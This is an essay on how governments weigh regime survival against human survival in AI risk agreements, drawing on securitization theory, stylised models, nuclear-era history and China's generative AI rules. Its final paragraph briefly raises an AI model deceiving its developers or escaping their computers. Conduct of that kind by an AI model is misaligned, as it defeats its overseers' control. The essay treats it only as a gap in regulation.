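# Regime survival and human survival in agreements on AI risk

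## What a government may want to survive: humanity, the nation or its own rule

Governments that compete to build artificial intelligence (AI) also talk to one another about limiting its dangers. They mostly discuss loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as in a biological or cyber attack. In November 2023, governments meeting in Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Two years later, in Beijing, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation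 can go on alongside the competition.

Much of the hope for agreements on AI risk rests on the idea that nobody wants to die. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. He points out that states with very different world views have worked together before on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation.

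Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, makes a similar case. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wants the two governments to keep a joint list of warning signs for dangerous models, track AI agents that malicious groups release, and let their universities work together on extreme risks. But he makes an exception for fanatical groups and rogue states, which might build an AI agent that nobody fully controls and use it for extortion. The danger to everyone else is what would make the agent useful to them. On his account, then, some actors would accept a risk to all of humanity for their own gain, but he does not ask whether an established government might do the same.

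Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, is more doubtful about the idea of a shared danger. Dong is an associate research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao is deputy director. The commentary opens with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warning a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and officials from rival countries nodded gravely, but their countries went back to competing. If the threat is real, Dong asks, "why can't even survival unite humanity?"

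Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between states. When Americans stress existential risk from the most advanced models, they draw attention to Silicon Valley's systems and make American firms indispensable partners in controlling them. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they already have regulatory expertise to extend. Chinese officials call AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance of the subject. States had less room to contest the dangers of nuclear weapons, because anyone can measure blast and fallout. There is no agreement yet on whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by machines or something else. Even a basic term like "loss of control" has no established definition for AI among Chinese writers, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

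Dong offers this as commentary and does not test it, and it doesn't mean that cooperation must fail. Two states could each describe the danger in a self-serving way and still agree that some outcome would be intolerable to both. Dong wants cooperation to continue, with the backers of rival models of governance learning from one another. But even if every government accepted one definition of the threat, they might still disagree about what it threatens.

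### The object of a security policy

Scholars of international relations use the term "referent object" for whatever a security policy is meant to protect. The term belongs to securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out at length in a 1998 book. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes the theory as a kind of grammar in which someone points to an existential threat to a valued object to justify exceptional measures. What counts as a threat depends on the object. For example, an epidemic endangers a population but may strengthen its government, while an independent press may cause a ruling party to lose power without putting anyone's life at risk.

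Political talk about security usually leaves vague what is to be secured. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that phrases such as "national interest" and "national security" may mean different things to different people, or nothing precise at all, and so allow anyone to put an attractive name on whatever policy they prefer. He thought "national interest" conveys little more than that a policy serves the nation rather than individuals, groups within the nation or mankind as a whole. Americans who appealed to it in the 1930s feared that business interests had captured foreign policy, but by 1952 those who appealed to it feared that policy makers were sacrificing the nation to the interests of all mankind.

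Wolfers also doubted that survival explains much of what states do. He wrote that the survival of major powers has rarely been at stake, and that most of what they call security policy protects other things, such as rank, respect, possessions and privileges. This matters for Greminger's argument because, if powerful states have rarely acted to avoid their own destruction, there is little evidence for predicting how they will act when destruction is possible.

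Regime survival, meaning that a ruling party, leader or governing group stays in power, is harder to find in official language because few rulers say they are defending their own positions. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, explains how they can do it without saying so. He argues that calling an issue a security problem is itself an act, like making a promise or a bet. An official who does this takes the issue out of ordinary politics and claims a right to use whatever means will block the threat. Only people who speak for the state can do this, so elites decide what counts as a security problem, and Wæver sees no reliable way to stop them from using that power for themselves.

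His clearest case is Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where "order" meant the survival of the system and its elites. Western governments had little to fear from their own citizens and used "security" mostly for military threats. Eastern governments feared their own societies and extended the word to economic ties and almost any contact with the West. Chinese officials today openly use a similar concept, "political security", which covers Communist Party rule.

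Regime survival concerns elected governments as well as dictators. Wolfers quotes a contemporary, Raymond Dennett, who held that almost any government under enough economic pressure will moderate or abandon an alliance if doing so might let "the regime" survive. An elected cabinet that drops a useful treaty to survive the next election makes the same choice, though with milder consequences for itself.

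In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy whose purpose is to protect humankind. It would address threats that come from human activity and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Sears argued that governments could make these threats worse by treating them as matters of national security. In an arms race, for example, each side makes itself safer against the other by building more of what endangers both.

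Sears's proposal faces two objections. Wæver had already argued that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" has no tradition or settled practice behind it. Hobson and Corry object that people who claim to protect humanity still have to decide who counts as humanity and what protecting it requires, and that a powerful group may present its own interests as everyone's. The second objection is especially strong for AI, because a government or company may say it must lead the race so that humanity survives, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it is sincere. Human survival may still be a meaningful aim, but a government can easily claim to pursue it, which is a reason to look at what that government will give up.

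No nation or regime can outlive humanity, but humanity can outlive any regime and has outlived many. Greminger is therefore right that even the most selfish ruler has a reason to avoid extinction. But that reason is limited, because a ruler who cares only about keeping power sees extinction as one way of losing it, along with a coup, a revolution or a lost election, and will accept more of one risk to reduce another.

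The survival of a regime and the survival of the nation are less closely linked. Wæver notes that an Eastern European government could always control things at home, in the last resort "with the help of friends with tanks". Those governments stayed in power by giving up much of their country's independence.

### A race and a pact in numbers

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. All the numbers in it are inventions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

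Let *e* be the chance that AI causes human extinction. Let *n* be the chance that a rival subjugates the nation, if humanity survives. Let *o* be the chance that the rulers are out of power at the end of the period, through a coup, an uprising or an election, if the nation survives. For simplicity, suppose that rulers always fall with their nation, which the Eastern European case shows is not strictly true. Then:

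- the chance that humanity survives is (1 − *e*)
- the chance that the nation survives is (1 − *e*)(1 − *n*)
- the chance that the rulers keep power is (1 − *e*)(1 − *n*)(1 − *o*)

Suppose a pact replaces an unrestricted race, and foreign inspectors check that neither side is building the most dangerous systems. The pact cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, but it raises the risk of subjugation from 5% to 8%, because the rival may cheat. It also raises the rulers' risk of losing power from 5% to 12%. They give up the growth and prestige of a lead in AI and some of the tools they use to watch their opponents, and they must explain to their supporters why foreigners are inspecting the country's data centres.

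| | Race | Inspected pact |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Subjugation (*n*) | 5% | 8% |
| Overthrow or defeat (*o*) | 5% | 12% |
| Humanity survives | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The nation survives | 0.855 | 0.902 |
| The rulers keep power | 0.812 | 0.793 |

The pact raises humanity's chance of survival by eight percentage points and the nation's by almost five, but it lowers the rulers' chance of staying in power by about two. Rulers who cared only about staying in power would reject it, and they could truthfully say that it exposed the country to a greater risk of foreign domination.

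These rulers would sign if the pact were less dangerous to them. They break even when 0.902 × (1 − *o*) equals 0.812, which happens when *o* is about 10%. Negotiators can therefore win them over without appealing to the risk of extinction, by exempting whatever the rulers rely on to stay in office. A rival can also reassure the rulers directly. In Wæver's account, Willy Brandt's West German government set out to stabilize the status quo with the Eastern bloc in order to overcome it, on the theory that Eastern rulers who felt less threatened would have fewer excuses to treat every contact as a security matter. The drawback is that such a policy also makes life easier for the rulers.

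The result also depends heavily on *e*, the risk of extinction in the race. With everything else held fixed, humanity does better under the pact once *e* exceeds 2%, the nation once it exceeds about 5%, and the rulers once it exceeds about 12%. Above 12%, the pact serves all three aims, so an appeal to self-preservation works on everybody. Between 5% and 12%, the pact is better for the nation but worse for its rulers.

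Nobody knows the true figure. Wong cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. That is one scientist's judgment about AI as a whole, while *e* in the example applies to a particular policy. Still, the range is wide enough to change the decision in the example, where the invented rulers race at 10% and sign at 20%.

### Gambling to stay in power

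In the example so far, a ruler who has lost office is no better off than a dead one. This is nearly true for some rulers but badly wrong for others, and the difference matters a great deal.

Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of losing power. An advanced AI system that would spot conspiracies early and make the economy grow would cut this to 20% if humanity survives, but building it carries a 15% risk of human extinction. The ruler's chance of keeping power is 60% without the system and 68% (0.85 × 0.80) with it. The gamble is terrible for humanity, but it improves the ruler's chance of staying in office.

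Let *v* be the value of life out of power, as a share of the value of life in power. The ruler's expected value is 0.60 + 0.40*v* without the AI and 0.68 + 0.17*v* with it, where 0.17 is the chance of being alive and out of office (0.85 × 0.20). The two are equal when *v* is 0.08 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.35. A ruler who thinks life after office is worth more than about 35% of life in office refuses the gamble. A ruler who expects to die on losing power would take it at any risk of extinction below 25%.

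With the same correction, the rulers in the earlier comparison prefer the pact to the race if they value life out of power at more than about 19%, because the pact makes them much more likely to be alive. The conflict between regime survival and human survival is therefore sharpest for rulers who have nothing to look forward to after losing office.

Political scientists call a milder version of this behaviour "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) derives it from a formal model of leaders at war, in which a leader knows much more about a foreign conflict than the public does. The public cannot tell whether a decision was wise when the leader made it, so it judges by the result and removes leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but once a war is going badly, it also gives the leader a reason to continue,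 even where a well-informed public would stop, because stopping means certain removal and fighting on might still bring a victory.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, reach a similar result without assuming any difference in knowledge. The leaders in their model care only about holding office, and keep it if more than half of the people who matter politically support them. As the outcome of the conflict improves, the chance of keeping office follows an S-shaped curve. It is low and flat for bad outcomes, rises steeply around the point where support crosses one half, and is high and flat beyond it. On the low part of the curve, a leader gains from risk itself. Suppose a leader needs an outcome of at least 50 on a scale of 100 to stay in office, and expects 30. Settling for 30 means certain dismissal. A gamble with a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of zero has the same average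 outcome, but gives the leader a 30% chance of staying in office.

Goemans and Fey trace this reasoning in Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare. By the end of 1916, German leaders had concluded they could not hold out much longer. They also believed that a peace without territory or reparations would bring down the monarchy, because the population would get nothing for its sacrifices except higher taxes. The leaders could have rewarded the working class with political reform instead, but to most of them that meant giving up what they were fighting to keep. So they chose submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey quote the historian Hans Gatzke, who judged that most beneficiaries of the old order saw the loss of their privileges as "at least as vital a threat" as military defeat.

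British leaders had more ways to stay in office. Britain was not yet a full democracy, but its leaders could share power by extending the vote, as they did in 1918, when they more than doubled the electorate. Their positions therefore depended less on the spoils of war.

Goemans and Fey chose this single case to show that the mechanism can operate, and they say that models of this kind are hard to test statistically. The German gamble also differs from a gamble on AI in an important way, which is how much the rival stands to lose. British leaders knew about the submarine threat and preferred to face it rather than offer terms that German leaders could accept. If an AI system might kill everyone, the rival government would share fully in the loss, so it has a stronger reason to offer terms the gambler would accept.

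Another, less comforting difference is that nobody would be left to punish a leader whose gamble ended in extinction, whereas the public in Downs and Rocke's model can punish a leader whose gamble fails. Voters or party colleagues who judge by results would see only the leaders who were lucky, and might well reward them.

The value of life after power varies between rulers, and other people can change it. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if they left a constitution of their own making in force. Exile used to offer another safe way out. The growth of international justice has made it less dependable, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, which gives this as a reason why rulers such as Libya's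 Muammar Gaddafi fought to the end. Yet Syria's Bashar al-Assad, whom the same article lists among the rulers unwilling to leave, later fled to Moscow, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) cites reports of fine dining, luxury shopping and video games. In the example, a guarantee of safety after office raises *v*, which suggests, uncomfortably, that immunity for a dictator might lower a risk to everyone.

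### The people who keep a ruler in office

Every ruler depends on supporters, and those supporters affect what the ruler will risk. Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has a chance of joining the group that keeps a leader in power, and calls that group the winning coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In a modern democracy it is all eligible voters, and the winning coalition is the large share of them whose votes put the leader in office. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

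Leaders reward their coalitions with private and public goods. Private goods, such as business privileges and licence for corruption, go only to members, while public goods, such as national security, the rule of law and public health, benefit everyone. A leader with a small coalition can make each member rich with private goods, but a leader who needs millions of supporters cannot, and does better by providing public goods. Under this theory, leaders with larger coalitions should therefore provide more public goods, even if democratic leaders are not better people. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita add in *Political Life Cycles* that, for a coalition of a given size, leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they have ruled.

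A lower risk of extinction is a pure public good, since nobody can reserve it for friends. Even rulers with small coalitions have a reason to provide it, though the theory seems to imply that they will neglect it. Their cronies would die with everyone else, and no private reward would make up for that. The cronies might still accept a small risk in return for a large reward.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that where the coalition is small and the selectorate large, a member who deserts the leader will probably have no place in the next coalition, and may in extreme cases lose his life. Life out of power is therefore worth little to such members too, so they can't be counted on to restrain a ruler who gambles.

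Elected leaders can usually return to a pleasant life after leaving office, which should make them more careful. But they lose office far more often than autocrats. Bueno de Mesquita (2000), in *Political Instability as a Source of Growth*, found that over two centuries, leaders in the most democratic countries lasted 2.98 years on average, against 6.70 in the most autocratic. Politicians who face an even chance of defeat have much to gain from anything that improves their chances of winning.

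Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lead in AI would cut an elected leader's risk of defeat from 50% to 35% but carry a 2% risk of extinction. Allowing for the risk of extinction, the leader's chance of staying in office rises from 50% to about 64%. The leader gains from pursuing the lead unless life after office is worth at least 87% as much as life in it. Elections therefore don't remove the temptation to gamble, although this leader accepts a much smaller risk than the desperate dictator does.

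The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appears. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reexamined the statistics behind the theory and attributed the apparent effect of coalition size to a biased method and to the overlap between large coalitions and democracy in general. If they are right, other features of democracies, such as courts or a free press, may explain the results credited to coalition size. The idea that leaders weigh their own survival in office does not depend on these statistics, but claims about how much the type of government matters for AI risk should be modest.

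### Objections to the arithmetic

One objection is that rulers care about more than staying in office. They have children and grandchildren, they want to be remembered, and many are attached to the people they govern. Bueno de Mesquita writes that personal welfare, rather than the national interest, drives all leaders, but he introduces their wish to stay in office as a premise. Goemans and Fey say they assume, for simplicity, that leaders care only about office. So neither work is evidence that rulers are indifferent to everyone else.

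Such feelings can be added to the example of the dictator who faces a 40% chance of overthrow and expects to die if it happens. Let *w* be the value the dictator places on the survival of everyone else, children included, with staying in power valued at 1. The AI system raises the chance of keeping power by 0.08 but creates a 15% risk of losing *w*. The dictator refuses if 0.15*w* is greater than 0.08, which means valuing everyone else's survival at least 53% as much as staying in power. Most people would easily meet that condition, and probably most rulers would too. The objection therefore defeats any claim that rulers in general would risk extinction to keep their posts. But concern for others deters a ruler less as the risk gets smaller. At a 1% risk of extinction, the same dictator would refuse only if everyone else's survival mattered more than 19 times as much as staying in power.

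Uncertainty about *e* can make a ruler less cautious, because experts disagree so widely that a ruler who would benefit from a low estimate can find a respectable one and sincerely believe it. Wolfers observed that the chance of a future attack is always a matter of subjective evaluation, and that nations react very differently to the same danger. A government that races may therefore care about human survival as much as any other government but have chosen the more convenient forecast. Outside observers see only the policy, so they cannot easily distinguish such a government from an indifferent one.

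A regime is also more than one person. The calculation gives "the rulers" a single chance of survival and a single attitude to risk, but a party may outlive its leader, and a general or minister may expect to serve the next government. This distinction mattered in Eastern Europe, according to Wæver. In earlier crises the ruling parties sacrificed the old leader, and a new one restored order and won back the elite's support. In 1989 that failed, and in his view the decisive change was within the elites. The regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy, but now nobody at the top wanted to be the one to issue the call to order.

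A ruler who wants to risk extinction needs engineers, security officials and party colleagues to go along. Some of them will have better prospects than the ruler after a change of leader, and all of them would die in an extinction. They can restrain the ruler, but only if they know about the risk and can act together. The German decision of 1917 suggests that this restraint is unreliable. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals shared the fear that a poor peace would end the old order, and as a group they were no more cautious than a single frightened ruler might have been.

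## Nuclear war: when ruling parties argued over what had to survive

Rulers seldom say in public how many deaths they would accept to preserve their political system. Between 1957 and 1963, the ruling communist parties of China and the Soviet Union came close to doing so. They were allies and both claimed to act for the workers of the world, but they disagreed about what would survive a nuclear war and eventually argued about it in print.

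### Half of mankind

In November 1957 more than sixty communist parties sent delegations to Moscow for the fortieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The Soviet Union had just launched its first two satellites, and on 18 November the Chinese leader Mao Zedong told the meeting that the communist countries had permanently overtaken the West, then spoke about nuclear war. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) gives an English translation of the interpreter's version of his words, held in a Soviet archive.

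Mao guessed that a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, but said this was probably too low. Even losing half "would not be that bad", he said, because the other side would have imposed the war. He had argued about this with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, who was more pessimistic. Mao had told Nehru that half of mankind would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

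The rest of the speech makes the remark sound less bloodthirsty. Mao was describing a worst case, and he called the losses "very scary". He summed up by saying that fifteen years of peace were needed, in which the Soviet Union would overtake America and China would overtake Britain. He also reminded his listeners that China had only grenades and relied on the Soviet atomic bomb.

People have argued ever since about how literally to take him. Soviet leaders later cited Chinese willingness to sacrifice hundreds of millions of people, and the Chinese government answered in September 1963 that the Soviets had distorted Mao's meaning. He may also have been bluffing. A country without the bomb has few ways to resist a nuclear threat, and one is to appear unafraid. We can't tell from the speech whether Mao meant it, because he would have said the same thing if he were bluffing.

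On any reading, though, Mao judged the outcome of a nuclear war partly by which political system survived it. He also assumed that half of humanity would live. He never said that socialism was worth human extinction, and his disagreement with Nehru was largely about the facts. In the earlier arithmetic, he put *e*, the chance of extinction, at about zero. A ruler who is wrong about what nuclear weapons would do can therefore endanger everyone without valuing the regime above the species.

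### The open letters of 1963

Chinese leaders called both imperialism and the atomic bomb a "paper tiger", something that looks fiercer than it is. Late in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev retorted that the tiger had "nuclear teeth", as Taiwan Today recounts. The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China set out its differences with Moscow in a letter of 14 June 1963. Exactly a month later, *Pravda* published the reply, an open letter to Soviet party members from the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU Central Committee, 1963).

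The main argument in the Soviet letter is that a nuclear war would kill the workers Marxists expect to overthrow capitalism, so it would not serve their cause even if it destroyed capitalism. The atomic bomb "does not draw class distinctions", the Soviet party wrote. It hits areas, and would kill millions of workers for every monopolist. The party quoted a Chinese collection from 1960, *Long Live Leninism!*, which promised that the victors would build a civilization "a thousand times higher" on the ruins of imperialism. It asked whether Chinese leaders had consulted the workers of the capitalist countries about this plan, and who would do the building if exploiters and exploited both lay under the ruins.

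Soviet leaders also questioned Chinese motives. They noted that Chinese communists had replaced "Workers of all countries, unite" with a slogan about the East wind prevailing over the West wind, which had no class content, and they suspected "entirely different aims". They thought Beijing was pursuing national interests while using the language of revolution. Mao seems to have been open to that complaint. In the interpreter's record, he leaves the slogan largely undefined at first, but in the version he edited for publication, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), he explains at once that it refers to the forces of socialism and imperialism.

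The Soviet position was not purely humanitarian. In the same letter, Soviet leaders declared that peace was the most effective way to strengthen the socialist system, that wars of national liberation were permissible and even unavoidable, and that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to use its nuclear weapons if attacked. They also predicted that if the imperialists started a war, the peoples would "sweep away capitalism and bury it", which is close to what Mao had said to Nehru. They were telling party members both that nuclear war would ruin everyone and that socialism would win it, presumably because a ruling communist party could not easily admit that history might end without a communist victory.

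Chinese leaders saw the Soviet line as a surrender. The Soviet letter lists their charges, which include betrayal of the international proletariat, cowardice before the imperialists and helping to restore capitalism in the Soviet Union. They also said Khrushchev had been reckless to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had then capitulated by removing them. Soviet leaders replied that the crisis had brought mankind closer to thermonuclear war than ever before, and that they had been right to choose a settlement. The Chinese press published nine commentaries answering the Soviet letter. The sixth, People's Daily and Red Flag's *Peaceful Coexistence* (1963), criticizes Soviet leaders for crediting their policy of coexistence with victories that the peoples of the world had won through revolutionary struggle.

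The Soviet and Chinese parties disagreed about what a communist government was for. Soviet leaders held that a revolution was worthless if nobody survived it. Chinese leaders thought that a party that gave up revolution to survive was no longer worth preserving. Neither side mentioned its own hold on power as something to protect, though "socialism" in both countries included rule by the party.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain began talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban the day after the Soviet letter appeared. On 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Chinese government refused to sign and called the treaty a fraud that protected the monopoly of those who already had the bomb. In *A Reply to Peking* (1963), the Soviet government accused Beijing of using official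 statements mainly to slander the Soviet party. China had an obvious national interest in objecting to the treaty. Soviet leaders had promised in 1957 to help it build a bomb but withdrew that help in 1959, and Chinese scientists were about a year away from their first test.

### Gorbachev puts humanity above class

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, took the argument of 1963 much further. In 1986 the party dropped from its programme the claim that peaceful coexistence was a form of class struggle. That autumn, a few months after the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev told a group of foreign writers and intellectuals that universal human values came before the interests of any class. He repeated the idea in a book in 1987 and at the United Nations in December 1988. Some of his colleagues objected, including Yegor Ligachev, a senior member of the party leadership, who insisted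 in August 1988 that international relations still had a class character.

In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other inspect missile bases and factories. In July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. By the end of that year the Communist Party had lost power and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

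Gorbachev expected lower military spending and a calmer world to revive Soviet socialism, so he did not think he was choosing humanity over his regime. The party's hold on power depended much less on the missiles he gave up than on censorship, its political monopoly and its readiness to use force at home and in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev weakened all three in the same years, although he could have signed the missile treaty without doing so. In his 1988 speech to the United Nations, for example, he said that every country must be free to choose its own system, which undermined the guarantee that had kept Eastern European governments in power.

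### Why appeals to humanity usually lose

Sears proposed a security policy for humankind in 2020 and wrote his 2022 doctoral dissertation on why great powers have so rarely adopted one. Scholars call securitization "macrosecuritization" when all of humanity is said to be threatened. Sears considers it to have failed when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject warns of the danger and proposes a way to escape it, but states do too little to remove it.

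He surveyed ten cases and treated four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The failures were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence. He studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

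In each case Sears looked for two competing accounts, one in which the technology threatened humanity, which called for mutual restraint, and another in which a rival country threatened the nation, which called for getting ahead. Governments acted on a danger to humanity when the great powers agreed on the first account, and failed to act when the second was dominant. The stability of the balance of power, the strength and aims of the domestic groups behind each account, and leaders' own beliefs about the threat all influenced the result.

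The attempt to control atomic energy is the clearest failure described in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), though it began with promise. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a phrase the paper quotes at the start of its argument. Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and send inspectors everywhere. No government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

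Soviet negotiators wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. Each side's plan would have left the other exposed between the two steps. During the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific and Congress passed a law restricting the exchange of atomic information, even with allies. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. On Sears's account, the fear of falling behind in an arms race had outweighed the fear of what the race might do to everyone. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows the same negotiations up to 1951 to find lessons for other technologies.

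Sears's explanation risks being circular, because a government that puts the nation first has almost by definition failed to put humanity first. It explains something only if the three conditions can be observed before the outcome is known, and three detailed cases are few for testing that. His sorting of the ten cases is also open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears died that year, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also suggests that limits on missile defences were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further, holding that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has yet succeeded. They attribute this to the habit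 of policy makers in a system of sovereign states of treating global threats as eternal, which makes it hard to declare an emergency over them.

*Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears with a related explanation based on time. It argues that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognized the danger, armies and alliances were already organized around the bomb. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but far worse, so each generation gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. If deterrence had a 0.5% chance of failing each year (an invented figure), a leader with a five-year term would face a risk of about 2.5%, but the risk over a century would be about 39%. Each successive leader could accept the 2.5% risk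 without being indifferent to humanity.

Sears's two accounts also leave out the regime. Stalin had a national reason to reject Baruch's plan, since it would have left the Americans as the only people who had ever built a bomb. He may also have wanted to protect his own rule, because foreign inspectors with the right to travel anywhere would have threatened a government that hid its prison camps and a famine from the world. Both motives lead to the same refusal, so in a theory whose only categories are humanity and nation, it counts as a case of putting the nation first.

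The nuclear history also gives some support to Hobson and Corry's warning that a powerful group may present its own interests as humanity's. In 1946 the United States spoke for mankind when it alone had atomic bombs, and its plan let it keep them until every other country had submitted to inspection. In 1963 Soviet leaders spoke for mankind while signing a treaty that made it harder for China to get nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union already had. The danger both governments warned about was real, since the bomb would have killed workers and capitalists alike. But a government without the weapon has a reason to distrust governments that have it, and may then discount their warnings about nuclear war.

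### What the test ban needed

Governments probably didn't have to put humanity first to sign the test ban. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, quotes Buzan and Wæver's observation that appeals to all humankind have rarely been able to compete with appeals on behalf of states. His 2025 article concludes that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. The test ban easily met that condition. Fallout from atmospheric tests landed on the signatories' own citizens, and the treaty made it harder for other countries to become nuclear powers, which neither Washington nor Moscow wanted them to do.

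Fear of losing everything explains the treaty better, but still not fully. The Cuban crisis had frightened both Khrushchev and President Kennedy, and the treaty let them show that they could agree on something. But it removed no warheads, and both countries went on testing underground and enlarging their arsenals, so it did little to change what would happen if war came. Fear explains why Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba much better than it explains the treaty.

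The treaty also required little of the people in power. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many to allow each year. American negotiators had come down to seven, while Khrushchev would go no higher than three. Because the treaty left out underground tests, each government could check on the other from outside its borders, and no foreigner had to enter a secret Soviet site. In the earlier example, this would be a pact that leaves *o*, the rulers' risk of losing power, unchanged.

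Kennedy, by contrast, was an elected leader under pressure at home to limit nuclear testing. Scientists and campaigners had spent years telling Americans what fallout did to children, and in September 1963 the Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. Many of those campaigners cared about humanity as a whole, and their work gave Kennedy a political reason to support the treaty whether or not he shared their concern. Soviet leaders faced no such pressure from voters. They accepted a treaty that put American inspectors at their missile factories only 24 years later, under a general secretary who believed that openness would save the Soviet system.

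## China's AI safety rules: political security and loss of control

The Chinese and Soviet parties argued openly about what should survive a nuclear war. It is harder to tell what Chinese officials want to protect from AI, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing accidents, and "AI security" to stopping spies, hackers and other enemies. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that *anquan* may refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the protection of models against hackers, or the control of politically sensitive content.

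Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. China's chatbot standard uses "security" in its English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed it to "safety" because they judged that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. Yet the first risk it lists is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which few English speakers would call a safety issue.

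### Political security comes first

Xi Jinping announced a "comprehensive national security concept" in 2014. It treats foreign and domestic threats as linked and emphasizes the danger that foreign subversion will destabilize China from within. Greitens (2025) writes in *Counter-Espionage and State Security* that the primacy of regime security is central to the concept. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also stressed regime security in an April 2024 commentary and called for the Party's "absolute leadership over state security work". Before becoming minister, Chen had been a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province and had run a campaign to enforce political loyalty in the internal security apparatus.

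Political security therefore outranks other kinds of national security, such as economic or military security. But officials drew up that ranking for threats like espionage, separatism and unrest, which don't require choosing between protecting the Party and protecting humanity. Officials' requirements for AI companies are better evidence of how they treat a danger to everyone.

### The rules for chatbots

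In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued binding rules for generative AI. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) first require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes prosperity, equality and patriotism. Providers may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, nor content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is obscene, or contains false information. The same article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, so the rules protect ordinary users as well as the state. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

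The Measures contain nothing about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public are exempt. These limits make sense if the danger is what a chatbot might tell people, but much less sense for loss of control, because a model could deceive its developers or escape from their computers before anyone outside had used it.

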